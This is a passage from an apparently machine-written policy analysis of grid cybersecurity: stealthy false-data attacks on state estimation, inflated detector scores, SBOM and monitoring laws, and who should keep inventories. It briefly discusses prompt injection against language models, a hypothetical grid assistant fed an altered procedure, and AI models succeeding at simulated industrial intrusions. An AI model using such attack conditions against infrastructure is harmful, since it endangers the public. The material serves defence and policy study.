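The attacker needs to know H, which requires detailed information about the network's layout and lines. The attacker must also control enough of the right meters. With m meters and n unknown quantities, any m − n + 1 meters are enough for some undetectable attack. In the example, that is 3 − 2 + 1, or two meters, and no single meter is enough. In a large grid, a well-chosen smaller set may be enough, but an attacker who wants a particular effect may need more. The exact result also assumes a linear model of power flow. Real grids are not linear, so an attacker who relies on that model may leave a small error behind.

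These conditions are hard to meet, but the layout data that the intruders sought at Littleton would help with the first. An assistant with access to detailed grid data could provide more. Information stolen quietly over a long period can therefore weaken a physical check years later.

Researchers have since proposed several defences. An operator can protect a set of n meters that is enough on its own to determine the state of the grid. In the example, if the meters on lines A and B are secure, the operator can detect any false total. The operator can also add independent sensors with their own communication lines, or periodically make slight changes to the electrical properties of some lines so that the attacker's copy of H goes out of date. All of these defences cost money, and the last interferes slightly with the grid.

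### Scores that flatter the detector

Most attackers won't meet Liu, Ning and Reiter's conditions, so operators still need to know how well ordinary process detectors work. Researchers often test these detectors on recordings from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant built for research at a university in Singapore. The recordings include several days of normal operation and then days with staged attacks.

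Many published detectors get high scores on this data, but some of the scores mean very little. They are usually F1 scores, which combine the share of attack readings that the detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Before calculating the score, many researchers apply "point adjustment", which counts every reading in an attack as detected if the detector flags even one. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that, with this adjustment, random guesses can score as well as the best published methods.

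Suppose a recording has 10,000 readings, including two attacks of 600 readings each, and a useless detector flags 1% of readings at random. It flags about 12 of the 1,200 attack readings and 88 of the 8,800 normal ones, for an F1 score of about 2%. But the chance that it flags at least one reading in a given attack is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8%. Point adjustment therefore counts nearly all 1,200 attack readings as detected, which raises the score to about 96%.

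The adjustment is sensible in one respect, since an operator needs one alarm per attack, not 600. But the adjusted score gives the same credit for an alarm in the first minute as for one after the tank has overflowed. It also makes the 88 false alarms look trivial beside 1,200 supposed successes. If the readings came once a second, the random detector would raise a false alarm about every two minutes.

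*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) suggested a more practical measure. It combines how far an attacker who knows the detector can push the process without raising an alarm with the expected time between false alarms. For the tank, a supplier might promise no more than 10 centimetres of undetected change in level and one false alarm a month. An engineer could compare the 10 centimetres with the height of the tank wall, but could not do the same with an F1 score.

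## What the law requires

No EU or US federal law requires a grid company's suppliers to provide an AI SBOM, and none of the monitoring rules requires an operator to link alarms by attack stage. Several binding rules come close to requiring one of these controls, but most were written for ordinary software and human intruders. Many of their deadlines fall in 2027 or later.

### A list that customers may never see

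The broadest duty to make an SBOM comes from the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). It applies to "products with digital elements", which means nearly any hardware or software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies". The 2021 US minimum elements had the same limit, which means a copy of Log4j deeper in the dependency tree could again go unlisted. The European Commission may later specify the format and elements, and could use that power to require more.

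National regulators can demand a product's software bill of materials (SBOM), but customers have no right to see it unless the manufacturer chooses to share it. Regulators may also collect SBOMs for a whole category of products to find out how heavily Europe depends on certain components, and can then pass on anonymised totals. In the PHP emergency, a grid company whose vendor kept its SBOM private would have had no component list to search.

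Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had 24 hours to send an early warning through the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, where appropriate in a machine-readable format. These duties begin only when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation. A company with its own copy of the product's software bill of materials could start looking for the flaw as soon as it became public.

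Old equipment benefits more from the reporting duty than from the SBOM duty. The main requirements, including the SBOM duty, generally apply to a product sold before December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards. The reporting duty applies to products of any age, even after support has ended, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. However, manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems.

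It is unclear whether the SBOM has to include a model. The Act defines a component as software or hardware, and software as computer code. Model weights are numbers, so a manufacturer could argue that they aren't a component. A regulator could reply that the weights are useless without the code that runs them and are part of the same software. Training data fits the definition even less well. The libraries around the model are ordinary software, so the duty plainly covers them.

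The Act is also hard to apply to prompt injection. A product must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" if the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. Every current language model is vulnerable to prompt injection, so a strict reading could keep all of them off the market. The final report on an attack might also never fall due if no fix ever becomes available. A more workable reading would require manufacturers to limit what an injected instruction can do. The text partly supports this reading because it also requires products to limit their attack surfaces and reduce the impact of incidents. Manufacturers would then have a legal reason to adopt bounded deployment.

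The Act also contains a small monitoring duty. Products must record relevant internal activity, such as changes to data, unless the user opts out.

### American rules on lists

The strictest US rule covers medical devices. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in effect since March 2023. A company seeking to sell a "cyber device", roughly one with software that can connect to the internet, must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM of its commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The FDA may refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is deficient. Manufacturers therefore need an SBOM before they can sell the device, which is probably a stronger incentive than the risk of a fine years later. The rule covers software components,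 and whether it also covers models and datasets is about as unclear as it is under the European law.

As part of a rule against Chinese and Russian components, the Commerce Department proposed that importers and manufacturers of certain connected-vehicle technology file a software or hardware bill of materials each year. Companies objected that the information was sensitive. The final rule, effective since March 2025, instead requires them to certify that they have checked their supply chains and to keep the supporting documents in case the department asks for them.

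Federal purchasing policy has moved away from a common requirement. President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 led to the NTIA's minimum elements for SBOMs. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed with memoranda in 2022 and 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains that the memoranda required agencies to obtain attestations, which are signed statements from vendors that they followed federal guidance on secure development. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM where appropriate, but the attestation was the main requirement.

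On 23 January 2026, OMB cancelled both memoranda. *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) reports that the replacement, M-26-05, lets each agency develop its own requirements. Morgan Lewis notes that the 2021 order remained in effect. The order and memoranda applied to a private utility's suppliers only if those suppliers also sold to the government.

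For defence, by contrast, Congress has required the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. Under the defence authorisation act for 2026, the framework must cover supply chain risks such as poisoned data, and the Pentagon must build it into contracts. A vendor that sells to both the military and utilities might keep better records for both, but the act gives utilities no right to see them.

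The G7's AI SBOM elements are not legally binding. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects them to spread anyway through contracts, insurance questionnaires and procurement rules, and thinks they may affect the standard of care, meaning what a court would expect of a reasonably careful company. Law firms sell advice on these requirements, so they have a reason to predict demand for it. A grid company can already put the G7 elements into a contract without waiting for legislation.

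### Rules on monitoring

The main US monitoring rule comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) explains that a new standard was necessary because existing rules concentrated on the electronic security perimeter, the boundary around a grid operator's important systems. They did not require operators to watch the network inside it, so activity by trusted vendors and staff, or by an attacker using their accounts, could go unmonitored.

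CIP-015-1 has three requirements. The operator must monitor the network inside the perimeter and evaluate unusual activity, keep the data associated with that activity, and protect the data from unauthorised deletion or changes. This should help detect lateral movement and preserve the kind of evidence that staff at the small Polish heat plant erased when they reset its controllers.

The requirement to keep data has a weakness, because the operator decides what counts as unusual. If an intruder uses the staff's own tools to move between machines, as Volt Typhoon did at Littleton, the operator may judge the traffic normal and delete it. Investigators who arrived ten months later would have little evidence to examine.

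The standard applies to systems that NERC classes as high-impact, and to medium-impact systems that machines outside the perimeter can reach over a network. It excludes local distribution, so it probably wouldn't have applied to Littleton, a small municipal utility. Smaller sites on the high-voltage grid have their own rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a proposal to require operators to detect malicious communications at low-impact sites. In March 2026, FERC (2026) issued a final rule with new baseline controls for these sites. The commission was worried about coordinated attacks on many small systems, like the one on Poland's wind and solar farms.

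FERC also thought that CIP-015-1 covered too little. An attacker could take over a login gateway or a badge-reader server outside the perimeter and then enter as a trusted user. NERC wrote a broader version, CIP-015-2, which FERC approved on 10 August 2026, and the American Public Power Association reported NERC's announcement a week later. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* gives the timetable:

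- 1 October 2028: control centres and their backups must monitor inside the perimeter.
- 1 October 2029: they must add the systems that control electronic and physical access.
- 1 October 2030: other medium-impact sites with outside connections, such as substations, must begin, along with supporting machines such as engineering workstations.
- 1 October 2031: those sites must add their access systems too.

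The last deadline falls more than eight and a half years after FERC first ordered this monitoring in January 2023. The delay has practical reasons, since some of the work requires planned outages at widely scattered sites. But between May and December 2026, AI models in AISI's tests went from a first success on a simulated industrial site to reliable success on a much harder network. An operator that waits for the legal deadline will be preparing for the capabilities attackers had several years earlier.

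Since May 2023, Germany has required operators of critical infrastructure, including energy networks, to use attack-detection systems that continuously and automatically collect and evaluate data from normal operation. Operators must detect attacks in general, but can choose whether to organise their alarms by kill-chain stage.

The EU's network security directive, NIS2, requires organisations in important sectors to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and to report significant incidents. Member states write the details into national law. The Cyber Resilience Act also allows them to set stricter rules, under NIS2, for the technology these organisations use, so a government could in principle require its grid companies to buy only products that come with a software bill of materials.

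### When the EU counts infrastructure AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a law about AI components in infrastructure. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, these include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

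Whether the Act treats an AI system in critical infrastructure as high-risk depends largely on whether the system is a "safety component". The Act's definition includes a component whose failure would endanger people or property, but its introductory text describes the infrastructure cases more narrowly, as systems that directly protect equipment or people, such as a monitor for water pressure. That text also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so an AI tool for kill-chain monitoring would normally fall outside the high-risk group.

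The Commission's draft guidelines, presented on 19 May 2026, leave what McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls a "narrow gateway", since a system has to meet several conditions at once. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, there is no formal timetable for adopting the guidelines, and they won't be binding even after adoption. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

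For a system that does qualify, the Act requires something close to both controls. The provider must document the model's design and the origin of its training data. Morgan Lewis notes that this overlaps with the G7 elements and that some of the information must reach the organisation using the system. The system must also record events automatically, and both the provider and the user must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is a useful minimum, but six months of logs would not have covered the first traces of the intruders at Littleton and at the large Polish heat plant, which appeared about nine or ten months before anyone stopped them.

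If a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, its provider must also report the disruption within two days of learning of it. The duty applies even if no attacker was involved, so it could cover a disruption caused by model drift.

The EU's duties for infrastructure AI do not apply until 2 December 2027. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026, the National Law Review reported. The Act will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarified this exemption, which depends on whether at least one unit of the system was on the market by the deadline. A vendor that sold one unit by then could keep selling the same design for years without meeting these duties.

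### Incident reports in the United States

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, will require many operators to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA must first issue a final rule, and reporting under CIRCIA is voluntary until that rule takes effect. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the rule had been at the White House for review since 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. CISA had already missed a legal deadline in October 2025.

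CISA published a new reporting form on 9 November that uses MITRE ATT&CK terms to describe attacks. The agency hopes to connect incidents at different organisations that would otherwise look unrelated. This is kill-chain monitoring on a national scale, and it might have helped in Poland, where the wind farm, the mobile operator and the small heat plant each held part of the evidence. But the form's incident types are malware, hacking, social engineering and insider threats, so an operator whose AI assistant gave bad advice based on an outdated grid note would have trouble classifying the incident.

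### The rules side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* is the source for the AI Act's penalty.

| Rule | Who is bound | List or monitoring | AI parts covered? | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers | Neither; reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Yes, within a covered product | 11 September 2026 | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
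| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Manufacturers | List, and activity records in the product | Software, yes; models and datasets, unclear | 11 December 2027 | Same |
| US section 524B | Makers of connected medical devices | List | Software, yes; models and datasets, unclear | March 2023 | FDA may refuse the application |
| US purchasing policy, M-26-05 | Federal agencies | Each agency decides | Each agency decides | 23 January 2026 | None set for vendors |
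| G7 AI SBOM elements | Nobody | List | Yes | May 2026 | None |
| NERC CIP-015 | Operators of high-impact and many medium-impact grid systems | Monitoring | Not specifically | October 2028 to October 2031 | Can exceed $1 million per violation per day |
| NIS2, as Germany applies it | Organisations in important sectors; attack detection for critical operators | Monitoring and incident reports | Not specifically | Attack detection since May 2023; NIS2 law since December 2025 | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important organisations |
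| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of AI safety components | Documentation and logs | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US CIRCIA | Operators that the final rule covers | Neither; incident reports | Not specifically | Awaiting final rule | CISA can issue a subpoena and go to court |

### The grid assistant in Germany

Suppose the transmission company is German and has used GridAssist since 2026. In early 2028, after the main EU deadlines, an intruder uses a stolen password to alter a switching procedure.

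The company may still have no SBOM for GridLM. The vendor first sold GridLM before December 2027, so it has to draw up an SBOM only if it has substantially modified the product since. A new version might or might not count as a substantial modification. Even if it did, the vendor could show the SBOM to regulators and refuse to show it to the company. The company's best protection is the contract it signed in 2026, since the Cyber Resilience Act allows any buyer to demand more than the legal minimum.

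For a newer product, the answer depends on where the software runs and who built it. The Act treats a remote service as part of a product if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer built it or had it built. GridLM would probably qualify, because the vendor fine-tuned it for GridAssist, and GridAssist includes software on the company's own machines. If the vendor instead rented a general-purpose model from an outside laboratory, the model would be a separate cloud service. If staff used the whole assistant through a web browser, with nothing to install, there might be no product under the Act. NIS2 would then require the vendor, if it was at least a medium-sized company, to manage its security risks and report significant incidents, but not to write an SBOM. A vendor could therefore avoid the SBOM requirement by moving its software to its own servers, where the customer can see least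 of it.

The monitoring rules help the company more. The attack-detection system it must run might flag an unusual login to the document portal, and the company would have to report the incident under NIS2 if it was significant. But neither duty requires anyone to compare the new procedure with the old one.

Whether the AI Act applies depends on what the vendor intended the assistant to do. A vendor that sells GridAssist for planning maintenance can reasonably call it low-risk. If the vendor sells it for switching advice during emergencies, the product fits the broad definition of a safety component but probably not the narrower description, which the vendor will prefer. The grid company can also take on the provider's duties if it puts a low-risk system to a high-risk use. This could happen without any decision by management if operators got into the habit of asking a planning tool which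 breaker to open.

A company that follows CISA's advice to keep language models out of safety decisions would avoid most of these requirements. It would also lose its legal right to the documentation and logs, though it would need them less.

### The grid assistant in the United States

An American transmission company would have even less legal help getting an SBOM. No federal rule makes the vendor supply one for the assistant, and the January 2026 change at OMB makes little difference because the company isn't a federal agency. Another NERC standard, CIP-013, requires operators to plan for supply chain risks when they buy important grid systems, but it doesn't require an SBOM. As in Germany, the company has to rely on its contract.

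From October 2028, the company must monitor the network inside its control centre's perimeter. The assistant is on the business network, outside that perimeter, and FERC has made clear that the standard doesn't cover a company's whole network. The monitoring might detect strange traffic on the grid data connection where it crosses the perimeter, but it wouldn't detect the stolen password, the altered procedure or the messages between the assistant and the vendor's servers.

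That could change if NERC's auditors decided that the assistant was itself an important grid system. NERC's test is whether a system's failure or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. An operator who acts on bad switching advice after five minutes could easily cause harm in that time. The company would argue that a person makes the decision and the assistant only provides text. If the company lost, the assistant would have to meet the full set of grid security standards, which would be very difficult with a model on somebody else's servers.

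If there were a power outage, the utility might have to report it to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. Utilities raised this problem again in the discussions covered by Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act's duty to report serious failures of high-risk AI, so the vendor might not have to report the failure to anyone unless its contract required it to tell the customer.

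### Should guidance become law?

OMB argued against mandates when it cancelled the attestation requirement. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". OMB also argued that the old policy ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements to suit their own needs.

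"Unproven" fairly describes SBOMs too, since nobody seems to have published a measurement of the time they save. "Burdensome" is more doubtful. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner replied for the industry group SAFECode that the attestation wasn't especially burdensome and that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the standard behind it. SAFECode's main objection had been that the form covered too few of the recommended practices. SAFECode's response is good evidence about well-run software companies, but weak evidence about a ten-person firm that makes pump controllers.

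OMB's criticism also applies more to attestations than to SBOMs. An attestation is a company's promise about how it works, and it is almost useless to a customer when someone announces a flaw in PHP. The customer can search an SBOM for PHP, and can sometimes check the SBOM against the product. So a government could accept all of OMB's criticism of paperwork and still require SBOMs.

The argument for mandates is that voluntary arrangements leave too much to the vendor. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) notes that companies have mostly disclosed vulnerabilities voluntarily, and predicts that the new European duties will increase pressure on them to fix flaws and tell customers. A common rule also removes the disadvantage of going first, since competitors face the same costs. Friedman and Leiserson's staged plan relies on this, but they want agreement on what an AI SBOM should contain before anyone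 has to supply one. That order seems right, given the uncertainty over whether European law treats model weights as a component.

Confidentiality is the hardest objection to answer. The Commerce Department dropped its SBOM filing requirement for vehicles because of it, and the EU also did not require vendors to give customers the SBOM. Both arrangements help regulators investigate after an emergency, but they don't help control-room staff during one. A narrower mandate could require vendors to give the SBOM to operators of critical infrastructure on request, under a duty of confidence, and to mark any parts they withhold. Attackers would gain little from this as long as operators protected their copies, and EU member states may already have the power to require most of it under NIS2.

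When the law requires monitoring, a regulator can check whether a company has installed sensors and kept its logs much more easily than whether anyone would recognise an intruder. If regulators check only the equipment, companies will have little reason to do more than buy it. FERC let operators choose their own detection methods, which is sensible while the technology changes so quickly. Regulators could also require a test every year or two in which hired attackers use a real engineer's password. Operators that failed would learn what they had missed, and regulators would have better evidence than a list of installed sensors.

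## Who maintains the inventories and who watches the alarms

The laws and contracts that cover the grid assistant do not specify who must update the AI SBOM each time the vendor retrains GridLM, or who must monitor the document portal for unusual logins at all hours.

The US Department of Homeland Security suggested a division of duties in a framework of November 2024 (summarised in WashingtonExec, 2024). Cloud providers would vet their suppliers and watch for unusual activity. AI developers would assess risks and support independent evaluations. Infrastructure operators would monitor how their systems perform and share what they learn with the developers. This is sensible, but the framework is voluntary and does little about the reasons each party has to withhold information.

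### Six candidates

The laboratory behind OpenBase knows the most about the original model, including its training data. One record serves every customer, so the cost per customer is small. But the laboratory may treat its data as a trade secret, and a full list of sources could lead to copyright claims. A developer that hosts its own model can see prompts from many customers and might notice when several of them face the same attack.

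GridAssist's vendor has build records that outsiders lack, so it can write the best list of ordinary software. It can also spread the cost over all its customers. But listing an old library with known flaws could lose the vendor a sale, and the vendor may go out of business. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 58% of respondents to the SANS Institute's 2026 survey said they would be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared.

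Many operators also hire an integrator, a firm that installs the product and connects it to the plant. The integrator knows which accounts it created and whether the connection to the ticketing system can write as well as read. After the handover, nobody pays the integrator to keep a record of these details current, and a careful record would expose any shortcuts it took, such as leaving a password at its factory setting.

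Only the grid company can see the whole system in use, and it would bear the highest cost. If it has 300 products and each gets a new version every three months, it would receive 1,200 software bills of materials a year, or almost five every working day. Round-the-clock monitoring needs at least five full-time analysts, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. The company may also prefer not to tell regulators, insurers or customers about an incident.

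A state agency can check reports from many companies against secret intelligence, and taxpayers cover the cost. But it sometimes has its own reasons for delay. At Littleton, federal officials spent an extra month studying the intruders, which may have helped other utilities but left Littleton's exposed.

An industry body such as WaterISAC can spread costs and spot patterns across its members, but it depends on what they choose to report and has little reason to embarrass the companies that fund it.

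For the grid assistant, a reasonable division of the work would be:

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record OpenBase's origin and training data | The laboratory | Nobody else knows them |
| List GridAssist's parts at every release | The vendor | It has the build records |
| Record accounts, permissions and connections | The integrator, then the grid company | They set them up and change them |
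| Record changes to procedures | The grid company | Its staff approve them |
| Keep prompts and answers | The vendor, with a copy for the grid company | The vendor has the text; the company knows which advice is dangerous |
| Watch the network at night | A shared monitoring centre | Few small utilities can afford five analysts |
| Suspend the assistant | The shift manager | The control room knows the state of the grid |
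| Link incidents at different companies | A state agency or industry body | No company sees the others' records |

### Contracts and false lists

Friedman and Leiserson propose a staged plan to get suppliers to keep their share of these records. It combines agreement on what an AI SBOM contains with pressure from customers and regulators. They fear that agreement alone could become an academic exercise. They want a neutral non-profit organisation to convene the parties, and their draft legislation would give a government official 540 days to settle the minimum elements for the AI that agencies buy.

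The memo would include a field only if suppliers can readily obtain the information and it helps with security. That should keep costs down, but the memo gives no cost figures, so a small vendor can't tell whether the work would take a week a year or a full-time employee.

In the first stage, before suppliers have to hand over lists, a customer could still ask whether a product contains a particular part or anything from a particular source. The grid company could find out whether GridLM derives from OpenBase without seeing the rest of the list.

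Friedman and Leiserson rely on contract law and laws against false claims to discourage the supplier from answering falsely. The US False Claims Act protects government money, so a private utility would depend mostly on its contract. A detailed list makes that contract easier to enforce. If the vendor's list omits PHP and an engineer finds PHP in the document portal, the omission may itself be a breach. It is much harder to prove that a vendor broke a general promise to follow good security practice.

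Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a law firm's advice to manufacturers, gives an example of what can go wrong without such records. A factory's AI inspection tool starts missing defects after the vendor updates the model. The owner can't tell whether the cause is drift, corrupted data or a compromised file, so it also can't tell who should pay. Foley recommends several contract terms:

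- The vendor states that its list and its history of the model are materially accurate and complete.
- It updates them when it retrains the model or changes important data, and warns the customer before the change reaches production.
- The customer has rights to audit and cooperation if inaccurate documentation contributed to a failure.
- The vendor obtains the same information from its own suppliers.

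Requiring vendors to promise a complete inventory could backfire, though. The best generator in the tests by Bhuiyan and colleagues missed a third of Python packages, so an honest vendor could be in breach on the first day. A cautious vendor might protect itself by marking most entries "unknown", which would make the inventory useless to the customer. A better contract would let the vendor mark gaps without penalty at first, set dates for filling them, and penalise the vendor for leaving out parts it knew about.

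The customer may also struggle to prove its loss. After a break-in through PHP, the grid company would have to show that, with a correct list, it would have shut the portal in time. A fixed payment for each false or late entry removes the need for this proof, although courts may refuse to enforce a sum far larger than any likely loss.

Negotiating any of these terms requires bargaining power. The laboratory behind OpenBase may have thousands of customers and no reason to accept a small vendor's conditions. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that a working group write standard contract language, as others have done for student privacy in educational software. A laboratory would find it harder to refuse a clause that a hundred utilities had put in their contracts.

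### Sharing part of a list

For a vendor that won't disclose its full inventory, Foley suggests tiered disclosure, an outside security review, or escrow, in which an independent third party holds the inventory and releases it under agreed conditions. Escrow would also help if the vendor went out of business, but it is too slow for an emergency unless the release takes hours instead of weeks.

*Trust in Software Supply Chains* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a technical way for the vendor to choose between full disclosure, selective disclosure and disclosure only when the customer needs to know. One method it mentions for selective disclosure uses hashes. In a simple version, the vendor gives the customer a hash of every entry in advance. If the vendor later reveals the entry "PHP 8.3.31", the customer hashes that text and checks that the result matches, so the vendor can't change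 the entry after an emergency begins. The vendor also has to add a random number to each entry before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could hash every known version of PHP until one matched.

Under need-to-know disclosure, the vendor reveals no entries. Suppose somebody announces a flaw in version 2 of a component and the vendor uses version 1. The vendor sends a zero-knowledge proof that the list behind a previously registered hash doesn't contain version 2. The proof shows this mathematically without revealing anything else about the list.

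However, the proof covers only the list, not the product. If the vendor's generator missed the component, the vendor could honestly prove that the list doesn't contain it, and the customer would wrongly conclude that the product was safe. A customer could also reconstruct much of a secret list by asking about thousands of components, so the vendor would have to limit the number of questions.

Xia and colleagues tested only a proof of concept. Their design relies on an oversight authority, such as a government agency or certification body, to decide which vendors may issue lists and to withdraw that right from vendors that falsify them. Losing that right would probably worry a vendor more than a lawsuit from one utility, but someone would have to pay for the inspectors. For most industrial equipment, a confidential copy of the full list is simpler, and control-room staff can search it themselves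 at any hour.

### The public flaw databases

Searching a list also works only if someone has described each flaw in a form that a program can match. Much of the world relies on two American services for this. The CVE programme, which the non-profit MITRE runs with US government funding, gives each flaw an identifier. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has traditionally added a severity score and the names of the affected products in a standard format.

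Both services have had trouble. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that the CVE programme nearly lost its funding in 2025 before a last-minute reprieve. Its workload is growing, partly because researchers now use AI to find flaws. The programme had published more than 67,000 entries by mid-September 2026, and the forecast for the year was 96,000, or about 260 a day.

NIST's database of software flaws has had a large backlog since early 2024, which the agency admitted it had been unable to clear (NIST, 2026). According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, NIST announced in April that it would still publish every flaw but add severity scores and product data only to priority ones. These are flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that federal agencies use or that the government classes as critical. NIST labels the rest "Not Scheduled". The Hacker News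 (2026) reports that this label also covers the backlog from before March 2026, apart from flaws already in the government's catalogue of exploited ones.

SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* quotes Kip Boyle, a security instructor, who agrees with the new policy and thinks companies should set their own priorities. His argument is fair for severity scores, since a plant engineer can often judge the danger to a particular plant better than NIST can, but it is less convincing for product data.

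In the grid assistant's list, PHP has the identifier `cpe:2.3:a:php:php:8.3.31`. A search finds a flaw only if the flaw's entry names the product in a compatible way. PHP is so widely used that NIST would probably add a product identifier to the entry. The entry for a flaw in an obscure pump controller might have none unless the controller's maker supplied it. The search would then miss the flaw, even if the flaw was public and the operator's list was perfect.

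Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that CISA published a plan in September to improve CVE records, but experts complained that it didn't address software identifiers. The experts also noted that CISA hadn't released the baseline figures, without which outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the records improve. NIST had asked the public in August how to modernise its vulnerability database, according to Poireault (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*.

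*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write CISA's role in the vulnerability programme into law through the 2027 defence bill, which might make another funding scare less likely. In August, however, officials warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). The government has also started Gold Eagle, a programme that uses AI to help coordinate the handling of flaws. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first but called the official promises overblown.

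An operator can reduce this dependence through its contracts, by requiring each vendor to publish security notices that use the same product identifiers as its software bills of materials. A search for affected products will then work even if NIST has not analysed the flaw.

### What the surveys say about operators

Most operators are far from able to do their share of the work. The best evidence for this comes from surveys by organisations that sell training or security products, and none appears to have used a random sample.

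*New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (SANS Institute, 2025) gives the main results of the institute's 2025 survey. The full report, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), acknowledges sponsors. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) covers the following year's survey. *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk* (gHale, 2026) summarises the third survey, from Honeywell, which sells industrial control systems and security products.

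| Survey | Respondents | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| SANS 2025 | 330 industry professionals | 12.6% had full visibility of the industrial kill chain; almost half of incidents detected within 24 hours |
| SANS 2026 | 696 practitioners | 13% had full visibility; 34% had an incident in the past year; 41% of incidents detected within 24 hours |
| Honeywell 2026 | More than 600 security leaders | 88% called their programme mature; 21% had a complete inventory of OT equipment; 33% had fully included OT in a central security operations centre |

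About 42 respondents to the 2025 SANS survey reported full visibility, as did about 90 in 2026. Even if the samples were random, chance alone could move the 2025 percentage by more than three points, so the surveys don't establish that visibility improved over the year. The largest gaps in visibility in 2025 were near controllers and process equipment, where an attack does physical damage.

Honeywell's inventory figure matters just as much for component lists. In the PHP example, the grid company needed an equipment register to find where it had installed GridAssist. If only one operator in five has a complete register, most could receive perfect SBOMs and still miss an affected machine. The figure also casts doubt on the claim by 88% that their programmes are mature.

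Survey estimates of incident rates vary widely. Honeywell found that 91% of energy and utility respondents had a significant OT incident in the past year, compared with 34% of all respondents in the SANS survey. The surveys cover different sectors and may define an incident differently, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the average utility.

### Does regulation reduce the harm?

The 2025 SANS survey found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as other sites but around half the financial losses and safety effects. Regulation may have reduced the harm by making companies separate their networks and practise recovery, but there are other explanations.

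Regulators tend to concentrate on large, important sites, which may already have more staff, better safety equipment and more money for repairs. Regulated sites may also detect more minor incidents because they have to look for them. Suppose a regulated plant and an unregulated one each have one serious incident and three minor ones. If the regulated plant notices all four and the other notices only the serious one and one minor one, the regulated plant will report about half as much harm per incident, even though both had the same incidents.

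The numbers may also be small. Muncaster gives the 2025 incident rate as 22%, or about 73 of the 330 respondents, and says 8% reported an effect on safety. If that means 8% of those with incidents, there were about six cases, and a split of two to four between equal numbers of regulated and unregulated sites would be a 50% difference. If it means 8% of all respondents, there were about 26 cases, which is still not many to divide between two groups.

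A better test would follow the same sites before and after a rule takes effect. The American grid rule on internal monitoring would allow this, because it covers control centres in 2028 but many substations only in 2030. Researchers could compare how harm changes in the two groups between those dates, if operators report incidents the same way throughout.

### Slower detection and untested manual operation

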